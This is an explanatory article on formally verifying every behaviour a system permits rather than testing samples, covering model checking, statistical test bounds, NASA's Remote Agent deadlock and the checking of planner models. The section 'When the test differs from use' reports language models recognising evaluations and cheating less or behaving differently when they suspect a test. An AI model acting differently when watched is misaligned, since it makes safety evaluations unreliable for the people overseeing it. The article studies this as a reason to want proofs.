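# Verifying every behaviour an AI system permits, rather than sampled outputs

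## What it means to certify every behaviour

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise requirement in every case the requirement covers. The usual alternative is testing, in which engineers run the system many times and look at the results. A proof, when engineers can produce one, also covers cases they never ran.

From the 1960s computer scientists wrote such proofs by hand for short programs. The method worked but was tedious and did not scale to large programs, as Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis recount in *Model Checking* (2009). In 1981 Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and Sifakis independently in France, published another approach. They described the system as a finite graph and had a computer search the whole graph. The three later won the Turing Award for this work, and hardware makers and government agencies came to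 depend on it. Researchers have since tried to prove comparable things about AI systems, from NASA's spacecraft planners in the 1990s to language-model agents in 2026. It is much less clear how much can be proved about a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a person wrote.

### A system with eight states

Take the airlock of a space station. It is a small chamber with an inner door to the station, an outer door to the vacuum, and a pump. Three facts describe it at any moment: whether the inner door is open, whether the outer door is open, and whether the chamber is full of air or empty. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. The controller follows these rules:

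- The inner door may open whenever the chamber is full.
- The outer door may open whenever the chamber is empty.
- An open door may shut at any time.
- The pump may fill or empty the chamber, but only while both doors are shut.

The airlock starts with both doors shut and the chamber full. A description like this, of states and the steps allowed between them, is called a transition system. A run is a sequence of states that begins at an allowed start and moves by allowed steps. The rules do not determine which button an astronaut presses next, so a verifier (a program that attempts the proof) treats this as a nondeterministic choice, meaning that any allowed option could happen.

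The behaviour space is the set of all runs or outputs that a system can produce under stated assumptions about its inputs and surroundings. For the airlock, this set is infinite because an astronaut can open and shut the inner door any number of times. A specification is a precise statement of what every behaviour must satisfy. The obvious specification for the airlock is that the two doors are never open at once.

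Because infinitely many runs can't be checked one by one, the verifier collects states instead. It begins with the starting state. One step from there leads to two new states, one with the inner door open and the chamber full, and one with both doors shut and the chamber empty. A second step adds the state with the outer door open and the chamber empty. A third step adds nothing new, so the search can stop. These four states are the reachable set, which contains every state the system can get into from its allowed starting states. None of them has both doors open, so no run, however long, can have both doors open at once. This kind of automatic search through all reachable states for a violation of a specification is called model checking.

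If an engineer drops the condition on the pump, so that it can work while a door is open, the search finds a violation in three steps: the inner door opens, the pump empties the chamber, and the outer door opens. A concrete input or run that violates the specification is called a counterexample. Clarke thinks it impossible to overestimate the value of producing counterexamples, and notes that some engineers use model checkers only for this purpose, because a counterexample shows them where the fault is.

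"Never both open" is a requirement about every moment of a run. Temporal logic, a formal language for describing change over time, expresses this with the operator "always" and has other operators for other kinds of requirement. "Eventually" means that something happens at some point in the run. "The outer door eventually opens" is false of the airlock, because an astronaut could keep opening and shutting the inner door for ever. If the designers think this looping counterexample is absurd, they can add an assumption that rules it out, but the proof then rests on that assumption. "Until" means that one condition holds up to the moment when a second comes true, and on the standard reading it also requires that the second does come true. "The outer door stays shut until the chamber is empty" therefore fails on the same loop, because the chamber never empties, even though the outer door never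 opens at a wrong moment. Such small differences in wording are easy to miss, and Sifakis warns that writing rigorous specifications is not trivial.

Clarke and Emerson's own logic also distinguishes what happens on every run from what can happen on some run. For instance, one can require that the system be able to return to its starting state from every reachable state, a requirement the airlock meets.

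### What a sample of runs can prove

Suppose a tester has no access to the rules and can only operate the airlock. She makes n independent runs and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p per run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate she cannot exclude at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A hundred clean runs put the failure rate below 2.95%, and a thousand put it below 0.3%. Getting below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. Reviewers of drug trials use the same bound when no patient has had a particular side effect, and the drug-safety guide *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the absence of a side effect in a trial does not mean the drug cannot cause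 it.

This is a statistical certificate, a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence because it rests on random samples. It is useful because the tester does not need to know what is inside the system, and the arithmetic is the same for an airlock as for a neural network with a trillion parameters.

Testing a sample of runs can miss a rare harmful behaviour. A program that makes 40 independent yes-or-no choices in each run has 2^40 possible behaviours, about 1.1 trillion. If exactly one of them is harmful and a tester sets each choice by tossing a coin, a million runs have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. An even chance would take about 760 billion runs, or 24 years at a thousand runs per second.

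The 3/n bound is correct in this case. After a million clean runs it places the failure rate below three in a million, and the true rate is about one in a trillion. The risk once the program is in use depends on what sets the 40 choices. If coin tosses set them, a service with a billion runs a day would hit the harmful combination about once in three years, which is acceptable for many purposes. If an attacker sets them, or one customer's ordinary habits happen to produce that combination, the failure can come on the first day. The bound limits the average failure rate over runs drawn the tester's way, so it applies to other people's runs only if they are drawn the same way.

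### When the test differs from use

This condition may not hold for language models, since a model may notice signs that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines leading models before release, gives an example in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account of AISI's findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

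A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96% does not by itself discredit the results. The evidence on whether suspicion changes behaviour is mixed. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to the top of a task built to tempt models into cheating: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

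At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially. Correct and false statements of the purpose moved success rates in opposite directions. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluation awareness, offers an explanation for gaps in either direction. A model might behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it has detected that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

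So testing could overestimate or underestimate the failure rate, and more test runs of the same kind would not reduce the error. Three million clean runs bound the failure rate only for similar runs. A proof over all inputs avoids this problem because it covers both inputs that look like tests and inputs that look like ordinary work. This is probably the best reason to want such a proof for language models.

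### State explosion

The obstacle is the number of states to check. If the space station had ten airlocks instead of one, there would be 8^10 combinations of states, more than a billion, of which about a million would be reachable. In general, n components with m states each can have m^n combined states, and a counter with n binary digits has 2^n. Clarke calls this growth, known as state explosion, the major problem in model checking. It is unavoidable in the worst case unless P and PSPACE, two classes of computing problems that most theorists believe are different, turn out to be the same.

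The search is efficient. For Clarke and Emerson's logic, search time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph multiplied by the length of the specification. The difficulty is the size of the graph. In 2009, Emerson put the comfortable limit for listing states one at a time at around a million. Memory has become much cheaper since then, but each added airlock still multiplies the number of combinations by eight.

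One solution is to describe sets of states with formulas instead of lists. For one airlock, "if the inner door is open the chamber is full, and if the outer door is open the chamber is empty" describes exactly the four reachable states. Ten such formulas, one per airlock, describe all the million or so reachable states of the station. Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student, realized in 1987 that a verifier could run the whole search on compact formulas like these. Clarke and colleagues used this method to check some systems with more than 10^20 states, and later refinements raised that to more than 10^120. But the method depends on regularity in the system, and some ordinary circuits lack the right kind. For example, the compact formula for the middle output digit of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows exponentially, whatever the order of the variables.

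Another method, bounded model checking, looks only for violations within a fixed number of steps. It is very good at finding faults. In one circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory cells and 9,499 inputs, it found a fault 37 steps deep in 69 seconds. But when it finds nothing, it shows only that there is no violation within that number of steps. To prove there are none at all, the engineer needs to know how many steps are enough to reach every possible state, and that number is hard to compute.

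### Trading false alarms for coverage

A more general remedy is to analyse an abstraction, which is a model of the real system simplified enough to make analysis feasible. For a proof about the model to hold for the real system, every step of the real system must have a counterpart in the model, which may also have extra steps. The model's behaviours then form an over-approximation, a set that contains every real behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. If nothing in this set violates the specification, no real behaviour does. This works for specifications about every run, but not for claims that some run exists, since that run might be one of the impossible ones.

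Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the outer door is never open while the chamber is full. She can ignore the inner door, which halves the number of states to four. Three of these are reachable: outer door shut and chamber full, outer door shut and chamber empty, and outer door open and chamber empty. The fourth, forbidden state is unreachable, so the proof holds for the real airlock.

Suppose she wants to show that the doors are never both open, but this time leaves out the air instead and keeps only the doors. In the real rules, the outer door opens whenever the chamber is empty, whatever the position of the inner door. Without the air in the description, the verifier must treat the chamber as possibly empty at any moment, so it produces a counterexample in which the inner door opens and then the outer door opens. On the real airlock, this run fails at its second step because the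 chamber is full and the outer door stays locked. The counterexample is spurious, the field's term for a false alarm, but it shows what the abstraction lacks. A widely used procedure, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, automates the repair. It checks the simple system, replays any counterexample on the real one, and, if the counterexample is spurious, restores enough detail to exclude it before checking again.

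Over-approximation also works when the states are continuous and can't be listed, because a verifier can track ranges of values instead. If a program computes x − x, where x is any number between 0 and 1, the result is always 0. A verifier that tracks only ranges treats the two terms as independent, so it subtracts one range from the other and gets a result between −1 and 1. That range is narrow enough to prove that the result stays below 2, but too wide to prove that it stays below 0.5, so the verifier raises a false alarm when checking the second bound.

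A verifier is sound if it never declares a specification satisfied when it is not. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the specification or finds a counterexample. Exhaustive search of the eight-state airlock is both. A check on one fixed over-approximation is sound but incomplete, because it can raise false alarms. Declaring the airlock safe after a thousand clean test runs is unsound, and so is treating a bounded search that finds no violation as a proof.

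### What to ask of a certificate

Even a sound and complete verifier proves one particular statement, and people easily mistake it for a broader one. Four questions clarify its limits.

- *Which object does the proof cover?* The airlock proof is about four written rules. The station also has wiring, motors and software, and the proof reaches them only if they follow the rules. Sifakis calls a model faithful when a checkable relation ties it to the real system. Engineers can generate such models fairly easily for chips. For programs it is harder, and in 2009 nobody knew how to do it for hardware and software together at the same level of detail. With an AI system, the object might be the trained network itself, or a simplified copy, or only a filter that stands between the network and the world.
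- *Which inputs?* The airlock proof covers every order of button presses. A proof about a neural network might cover every possible input, or only small changes to a single picture.
- *Which specification?* An airlock whose doors never open at all satisfies "never both open". A computer can check whether a list of requirements contradicts itself, but Sifakis reports no consensus on how to make sure the list leaves out nothing important. This will be a much bigger difficulty for a language model, where people want things like "do not deceive the user" that nobody has managed to state precisely.
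- *Which assumptions about the surroundings?* The proof takes for granted that the controller knows whether the chamber is full. If the pressure sensor sticks at "empty" while the inner door is open, the outer door unlocks, and the controller has followed every one of its rules.

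## Deep Space 1: a deadlock that thousands of test runs missed

In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent, an AI program, controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for parts of one week. Two years earlier, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had exhaustively searched a model of part of the program and found a timing error. An error of the same form, in code that the model did not include, stopped the program in flight.

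### The program and its tests

Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. Remote Agent took goals instead, such as "thrust the ion engine for at most 12 hours". Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe its three main parts:

- The planner turned goals into a schedule, using a written model of the spacecraft. To work out the craft's position, for example, it scheduled pictures of certain asteroids and the turns needed to point the camera at them.
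- The executive carried out the schedule. It broke each task down into commands and ran many tasks at once.
- The diagnosis system, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with what the commands should have produced. If the camera's sensors did not match a command to switch it on, Livingstone inferred the likeliest fault and proposed a repair.

People wrote all of this by hand, and nothing in it came from training.

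The team could not test every situation the program might meet. The most realistic test rigs ran no faster than real time and other teams needed them too, so on one of them the team managed only ten tests in four weeks. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe the compromise as a pyramid, with many varied tests on cheap simulators at the bottom and a few standard ones on realistic hardware at the top. The formal tests that Bernard and colleagues list come to about 3,400 runs:

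| Platform | What ran on it | Tests | Releases | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | The planner alone | 269 | 6 | 1,614 |
| Babybed | Remote Agent with simple simulators | over 300 | 6 | over 1,800 |
| Papabed | Flight-type computer, official simulators | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Hotbench | Spare flight hardware | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| DS1 Testbed | Spare flight hardware | 2 | 1 | 2 |

As a last safeguard, a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection could switch Remote Agent off.

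### How SPIN explores interleavings

The executive was the hardest part to test because it ran many tasks on one processor. The scheduler switched between tasks at moments the tasks did not control, so their steps could mix in many orders, called interleavings. Two tasks of ten steps each have 184,756 interleavings, and three have about 5.6 trillion. Each test run shows only one interleaving, and the tester cannot choose which.

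In April and May 1997 the Ames researchers analysed the core of the executive with SPIN, a model checker for programs made of several communicating processes (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*). Holzmann (1997) reports in *The Model Checker SPIN* that it had already found design errors in practical systems, such as the code that controls telephone exchanges.

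SPIN treats every switch between tasks as a nondeterministic choice. This is practical because it stores states rather than runs. Two ten-step tasks have only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, and three have 1,331, although shared variables will raise these numbers. SPIN also skips some orders that make no difference. If the next steps of two tasks don't affect each other, both orders lead to the same state, so SPIN needs to follow only one.

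A requirement containing "eventually" takes more work to check because the counterexample is an endless loop, as with the airlock. SPIN turns the negation of the requirement into a small automaton, runs it in step with the model, and looks for a reachable loop in which the event never happens.

### Five errors in a 500-line model

SPIN could not read the executive's code, which was in the programming language Lisp, so the researchers rewrote the relevant part by hand in SPIN's modelling language. About 3,000 lines of Lisp became a 500-line model. The model covered how tasks claim the conditions they depend on. One task may need the camera on while another needs it off, so each task must first lock the condition it needs in a shared table. A background process, the daemon, compares this table with a database of what is currently true on board. If a locked condition stops being true, the daemon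 must interrupt the tasks that rely on it.

The researchers checked two properties. The release property was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. The abort property was that whenever a locked condition breaks, every task relying on it eventually ends, either by itself or because the daemon aborts it.

The checks found five errors. One broke the release property, three broke the abort property, and the fifth only ran some code twice unnecessarily. The release error occurred because the programmers had protected a task's code so that an interrupted task would still release its locks, but had not protected the releasing step itself. If the daemon interrupted the task during that step, the task ended without releasing the lock.

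Each search covered 3,000 to 200,000 states and took half a second to 20 seconds. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks. According to Havelund and colleagues, Remote Agent's programmers said testing would probably not have found these errors, so the analysis was worth the effort as a way of finding faults.

### The race, step by step

The error that matters for the flight is one of those that broke the abort property. The daemon is asleep most of the time and does not run until a signal wakes it. Each change to the lock table or the database sends this signal and adds one to a counter. The programmers had foreseen that a change might arrive while the daemon was already running, when the signal would have no effect. So before going back to sleep, the daemon compares the counters with the total it last recorded and repeats its loop if they differ.

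SPIN found an order of events in which this precaution fails:

1. The daemon checks the lock table and finds everything consistent.
2. It compares the counters with its recorded total. They match, so the next step is to sleep.
3. Before the daemon takes that step, a condition breaks on the spacecraft. The counter goes up and the signal goes out, but the daemon is not yet asleep, so the signal has no effect.
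4. The daemon goes to sleep. It has already done its comparison and does not repeat it.

The broken condition now goes unnoticed, and the tasks that depend on it keep running. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first. The researchers suggested putting the comparison and the sleep into a critical section, which is code that the scheduler may not interrupt to switch to another task.

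### The same error in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 a.m. California time on Monday, 17 May 1999. It made a new plan in response to a simulated camera fault, and later started the ion engine. Around 7 a.m. the next day, the team saw that it had not switched the engine off. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the spacecraft and the rest of Remote Agent were working properly. The team gathered data and ended the run, having achieved about 70% of the experiment's objectives.

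By late that afternoon they had found the cause. Two threads in the executive (a thread is a task that runs alongside others) took turns waking each other. The first checked a counter, slept if nothing was new, and on waking sent the signal that the second was waiting for. The second did its work and signalled back. In flight, the second thread's signal arrived after the first had checked the counter but before it fell asleep. The first then waited for a signal that had already been sent, and the second waited for one that only the first could send. This deadlock was worse than the daemon's case, because any later change on board would have woken the daemon, but nothing in the normal running of these two threads could wake either of them.

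The team wrote a fix, but the mission's managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. They approved a new six-hour run with the faulty code instead. Experience on the ground suggested that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did. The run on 21 May finished without a deadlock, and the experiment met its remaining objectives.

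### What 3,000 clean runs had shown

The team ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth and never saw this bug, the computer scientist Nicola Muscettola recalls in *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a news release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission. By the 3/n bound, that would put the failure rate below 0.1% per run, at 95% confidence, but the first run in space failed.

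This could have been bad luck, but the bound does not strictly apply, because the ground runs were not a random sample of flight conditions. If Muscettola's figure counts roughly the runs in the table above, close to half of them tested only the planner and could not have revealed a deadlock in the executive. The team also repeated the same tests for each of six releases, and the program changed between them.

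Timing is probably the bigger problem, because whether a race causes a failure depends on exactly when the scheduler switches tasks. Havelund and colleagues note that this timing is highly sensitive to the operating system and to whatever else is running. The Babybed's processor differed from the spacecraft's, and its simulators could skip idle time. Only 32 of the formal runs connected Remote Agent to the real flight software, and 32 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 9%.

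The failure looks less surprising when testing is counted in hours instead of runs. Havelund and colleagues report over 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed. If the deadlock occurs at the same constant hourly rate on the ground and in space, 300 hours without one put that rate below about 1% per hour, which still allows an 18% chance of a deadlock in the first 20 hours of flight. On the same assumption, one deadlock in some 320 hours suggests about a 2% chance of another in the next six hours, so flying again without the fix seems to have been a reasonable risk.

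### Why the earlier analysis did not prevent it

After the 1997 SPIN analysis ended, the programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight, so the analysis did not cover it. Havelund and colleagues add that they had aimed to try out the technique, and had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify the whole executive.

Even for the part of the program the researchers modelled, a search that found no errors would not have proved that there were none. They chose by hand which details to drop and allowed only a small number of tasks and conditions. They did not prove that the model was an over-approximation, meaning that every behaviour of the Lisp program had a counterpart in it. All the errors they found in the model were also in the Lisp code, so there were no false alarms, but they acknowledge that the simplification may have left out other errors.

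The Ames group's second analysis used a model that could lack a behaviour of the real program. The group heard about the failure during the experiment and tried to find the error over a weekend without talking to the people who had fixed it. One team read the executive's code on Friday and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second team built a small model of them in the programming language Java, and a translator called Java PathFinder converted it for SPIN. By Sunday morning SPIN had reported the deadlock. To keep the number of states small, the model's event counter went 0, 1, 2 and then back to 0. If exactly three events arrived between two comparisons, the real program would detect a higher count and carry on, but the model would detect no change and go to sleep.

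SPIN found the deadlock despite this problem, and the group later built a tool that avoids it by replacing the counters with yes-or-no facts, such as whether a thread's recorded count equals the current one. An automatic prover works out how each line of the program changes these facts, and where it can't determine a fact's new value, the model allows both. The resulting model is an over-approximation of the Java program. Someone still had to translate the Lisp into Java by hand, and no tool checked the translation.

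The weekend exercise is weaker evidence for model checking than it may appear, because SPIN did not find the fault unaided in the full program. Members of both teams first recognised the pattern from 1997 by eye, which narrowed the search considerably. SPIN then demonstrated the fault they suspected.

### The cost of models made by hand

In 1997 the analysis took people weeks of work and the computer only seconds. Lowry estimates in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions* that one person could analyse about 30 lines of code a day that year. By 2002 the figure was 1,000, largely because a new version of Java PathFinder checked compiled Java programs directly and came with tools that automated much of the simplification. At 30 lines a day, one person would have needed about 21 working years to analyse the 160,000 lines of flight software on Mars Pathfinder, which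 landed in 1997. At 1,000 lines a day, it would have taken about 160 working days.

These figures assume that effort grows in proportion to program length, which is optimistic. Java PathFinder has to store every state it reaches, so a large program can exhaust the computer's memory no matter how quickly people prepare the program for checking. Lowry adds that software is harder to check than chips because it is less regular, distant parts of a program affect one another more often, and its state includes everything the program keeps in memory.

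Bernard and colleagues concluded that their tests had targeted the wrong part of the software. They had chosen tests to exercise the models of the spacecraft, expecting to test the general-purpose code, including the executive's, as a side effect. They recommended formal verification for that code. It is expensive, but the code stays the same from one mission to the next, so several missions can share the cost. The models change with each mission, so engineers would have to check them again every time.

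## Checking every plan a spacecraft planner could make

Remote Agent's executive failed because of timing, but a planner can also fail because its domain model is wrong. A planner combines a general search program, called the engine, with a domain model, which describes the actions, resources and constraints the engine uses to build plans. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005), in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, report that most errors turn up in the domain models, which can be inconsistent, incomplete or inaccurate.

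These errors matter because the engine builds plans only from what the model allows. Suppose the model of a satellite lacks the rule that the camera covers must be shut before the satellite turns. The engine can then produce a plan that turns the satellite with the covers open, and for some goals that may be the quickest plan. An unnecessary rule excludes good plans and can leave the engine with no plan at all.

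A planner is sound if every plan it returns obeys the model and reaches the goal. The set of all action sequences that the model allows is therefore an over-approximation of a sound planner's plans: it includes every plan the planner could return, and possibly others. If a verifier searches this whole set and finds nothing harmful, it proves that none of the planner's possible plans is harmful, without analysing how the planner chooses. The planner could even be a neural network, as long as something else ensured that its plans obeyed the model.

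At JPL the usual way to test a domain model was to give the planner various goals and read the plans it produced. Reading took so long that engineers inspected only about a hundred plans, according to Havelund, Groce and colleagues in *Automated Testing of Planning Models*. Even if those plans were drawn at random and none was bad, the 3/n bound allows a failure rate of nearly 3%. JPL's planner, Aspen, is also poorly suited to finding bad plans. It uses rules of thumb to find one good plan quickly and skips most of the alternatives, so the model may permit kinds of plan that Aspen never returns.

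The alternative is to give the domain model to SPIN, the model checker from the Remote Agent analysis, and have it search billions of possibilities. Smith, Holzmann and colleagues did this for a planner's input model in *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (2005). Havelund and colleagues then wrote MAP, a tool that automatically translates Aspen's domain models into SPIN's language.

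### A rover that drills and reports

Their worked example is a planetary rover with one battery, one data buffer and three activities:

- *Drill* uses 70 units of power for a hole of the chosen depth. It needs an empty buffer and leaves it full.
- *Uplink* sends the results to a spacecraft and uses 30 units.
- *Charge* adds 25 units.

The battery starts at 75 units, holds at most 100 and must never fall below 10. Drilling and uplinking cannot use the buffer at the same time. An experiment consists either of drilling, uplinking and charging, with charging finished before drilling ends, or of charging alone.

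MAP turns each activity into a process with a beginning step and an end step. Each step waits until its conditions hold, then changes the power level or the buffer. SPIN explores every order in which these steps can happen. An engineer can get a plan from a model checker by having it check the claim that no such plan exists. For example, if the claim is that no run ever completes an uplink, any counterexample is a plan for completing one.

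The first search returned a run in which the rover uplinks before it has drilled anything. The model's rule for uplinking reserved the buffer but did not require it to contain data. Havelund and colleagues then required the buffer to be full before an uplink and empty afterwards.

They repeated the search and SPIN found no counterexample. Normally that is good news, but here it meant that the rover could never send its results. The battery starts with 75 units and gains 25, while drilling and uplinking together use 100, which leaves 0 when the minimum is 10. They raised the starting charge to 85 and the capacity to 110. The arithmetic for three possible orders shows the effect:

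| Order in which activities start | Power, starting at 75 | Power, starting at 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Drill, charge, uplink | Blocked: drilling would leave 5 | 85, 15, 40, 10 |
| Charge, drill, uplink | 75, 100, 30, then blocked: uplinking would leave 0 | 85, 110, 40, 10 |
| Uplink, charge, drill (possible only without the new buffer conditions) | 75, 45, 70, then blocked: drilling would leave 0 | 85, 55, 80, 10 |

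Only the order that charges first needs the larger capacity. After the change SPIN returned an acceptable plan: drill, charge, uplink.

This showed that a good plan existed, but not that every plan was good. For the last check, SPIN searched for a run in which an uplink was completed with no drilling completed before it, and found none. The model is small enough for SPIN to search every run, so this proves that no plan uplinks without drilling first.

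The order of the checks mattered. With the battery still at 75 units, the rover would never have uplinked, so the last check, that it never uplinks too early, would also have passed. An engineer who ran only that check would have approved a useless model.

It is also easy to specify a property that is too strong. "Every run eventually uplinks" is false even for the repaired rover, because an experiment may consist only of charging. A domain model contains many such runs that achieve nothing useful, which the planner is meant to avoid. Havelund and colleagues therefore found it most natural to describe a bad plan and use SPIN to show that none exists.

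### Earth Observer 1

The real case was Earth Observer 1, a NASA satellite that photographed the Earth's surface. Its software compared new pictures with old ones, and when it detected a flood or a fire, it could set a goal of taking a closer look. Aspen then made the plan on board. The domain model had about 7,300 lines and well over 100 activities, and MAP turned it into about 4,000 lines for SPIN.

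The model's designers worried about the satellite's data recorder, which two imaging instruments shared. A plan that let one activity read from the recorder while another wrote to it could corrupt the data. The specification was that reading and writing never overlap. Havelund and colleagues ran two searches, each on one processor and again on eight:

| States explored | One processor | Eight processors |
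|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 11.6 minutes | 89 seconds |
| 2.5 billion | 2.6 days | 8 hours |

Neither search found a violation, but both were incomplete. To save memory, SPIN recorded each state by marking a few bits in a large table, at positions computed from the state, instead of storing the state in full. If earlier states have already set all of a new state's bits, SPIN treats the new state as already visited and skips it, along with anything reachable only through it. This kind of search can therefore miss violations, although any violation it reports is a real run of the translated model.

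Havelund and colleagues say they can verify "with high probability" that there are no unsafe plans. This is not a statistical guarantee, because SPIN did not choose states at random and the researchers did not estimate how many states the model has. Still, SPIN explored 2.5 billion states, far more than anyone could have covered by reading plans.

The satellite's own engineers had relied on testing. In a paper in the 2005 workshop volume, Benjamin Cichy and colleagues counted the conditions that could vary at the start of a test. Even with only a normal and a faulty value for each, there were 2^36 combinations (over 68 billion). One test took a few hours, so they could not run them all and instead varied conditions around a typical week of operations. In six months their test system simulated over six years of flight, or about 300 of these week-long cases. Other software on board checked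 the planner's activities again before carrying them out, and the satellite's original flight software could reject dangerous commands.

These layers were not fully independent. The team generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's domain model, which kept the two consistent but would also have copied any mistake. In the printed example, the cover of Hyperion, one of the two instruments, must be open for calibration according to the text, but the condition is "closed" in both the model and the generated check. This may be only a slip in the example. The team did have one safeguard against such errors, a separate program that checked the commands for safety violations during testing and was developed without reference to either model.

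MAP's translation also omitted durations and other time values, real numbers, priorities, and a way for an activity to pass a result back through one of its parameters. Where a domain model called a C++ function, someone had to rewrite the function by hand. In the rover example, that function calculated the power needed for drilling, at ten units per unit of depth.

Dropping durations is fairly safe for a specification about the order of events. Any order that can happen with real timing can also happen when timing is ignored, so the main risk is a false alarm. But some safety rules limit time itself. Hyperion could overheat if it stayed on for more than 19 minutes, and a model without durations cannot express that limit. The other omissions might remove real plans from the search. Havelund and colleagues describe the translation as relatively faithful, but they did not prove that it was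 an over-approximation.

### Keeping time in the model

Some years earlier, in *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund had translated models for Remote Agent's own planner, including durations, into timed automata, which are transition systems with clocks. All the clocks run at the same speed, a step can reset a clock to zero, and conditions on the clocks determine when a step may happen and when it must.

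In their example, a rover fetches a rock. It waits at the spacecraft for up to 10 time units, drives for 5 to 20, and takes 3 to 9 to collect the rock. The translation starts a clock at zero when collecting begins. The rover may finish collecting once the clock reaches 3 and must finish by the time it reaches 9. The rover and the rock are separate automata, and a shared signal ensures that collecting ends at the moment the rock is on board.

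UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, stores bounds on the clocks instead of single readings, so one set of bounds covers infinitely many readings. Khatib and colleagues used it to check whether the rock could ever be with the rover, and it returned a run that matched the planner's plan. The three stages together take between 8 and 39 time units.

They intended to use such checks to find missing constraints, for instance by testing whether two conditions that are meant to exclude each other could ever hold at the same time. But the translation worked well only for models of limited size and complexity. They judged complete planning models much too complex for it and said someone would first have to build simpler, abstract models. MAP later handled a mission-sized model, but without the durations.

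### Counterexamples that no planner would return

A model checker reports any sequence that breaks the specification, whereas a planner returns only sequences that reach its goal. Shrinah and Eder (2018) object in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* that checks of domain models had ignored this difference, and so could report "bad plans" that no sound planner would produce.

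One of Shrinah and Eder's examples comes from the work of Smith and colleagues. The planner had to schedule five data-producing activities. The buffer held four blocks of data, and two other activities could free space in it. Smith and colleagues used SPIN to check whether every plan would include all five. SPIN returned a sequence that ran the two space-freeing activities first, while the buffer was empty, then filled the buffer with four blocks and could not continue. Shrinah and Eder point out that a planner looking for five activities would have discarded this sequence. A designer who treats it as a fault may add unnecessary constraints to the model, which could block useful plans or introduce real errors.

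Their remedy is to accept a counterexample only if it also reaches the goal. They demonstrate it on a diver who explores a flooded cave. Each swim between two places and each photograph uses up one oxygen tank, and the diver can surface only at the entrance. The specification is that the diver is never inside the cave without a full tank within reach. The goal is to photograph the first chamber and get out of the water. Shrinah and Eder ran four checks, each demanding more of a counterexample than the one before:

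| What the counterexample had to do | What SPIN found |
|---|---|
| Strand the diver | The diver takes one tank, swims in and cannot return |
| Also take the photograph | The diver takes two tanks, swims in, takes the photograph and cannot return |
| Also get the diver out of the water | The diver takes four tanks, completes the dive, then goes back in and runs out |
| Also break the rule before reaching the goal | Nothing, after an exhaustive search |

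The last two checks show why the goal alone is not enough. A planner stops when it reaches its goal, so what the diver might do afterwards is irrelevant. Shrinah and Eder therefore change the model so that no step can follow once the goal holds. In this modified model, SPIN checks that every run satisfies

(eventually g) → (always p),

where g is the goal and p is the safety requirement. A violation must reach g and break p at some point on the way. If there is none, every plan for that goal is safe, because cutting off the steps after the goal removes no plan that stops when it first gets there.

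The last condition matters because a planner that reaches its goal, does something else and then returns to the goal could do harm in a part of the plan that the check has cut off. Shrinah and Eder therefore limit their result to planners that never return a plan with unnecessary steps. Their claim that the method reports only genuine counterexamples seems too strong, because the modified model forbids extra steps after the goal but not before it. If a rover could make a dangerous and pointless detour and still reach its goal, SPIN would report the detour, although a planner that avoids unnecessary steps would never include it. This produces false alarms but does not hide any unsafe plan that such a planner could return.

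This method gives fewer false alarms but a narrower proof, because each check covers only one starting state and one goal. The engineer must repeat it for every other goal. The effect on search time varies. In a test model with no errors, SPIN visited fewer states than in an unconstrained search because it could stop at the goal. When there was an error on the way to the goal, it visited more, because it still had to reach the goal after finding the error.

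The objection is correct about counterexamples, but it does not apply to a search that finds none. If a complete unconstrained search finds no violation, the result holds for every goal from that starting state, which a goal-constrained check cannot establish. The recorder check on Earth Observer 1 found no violation, so its limitation is that the search was incomplete. Requiring a particular goal would also suit that satellite less well than the diver, because the satellite set itself new goals in flight and could start on each from a different state.

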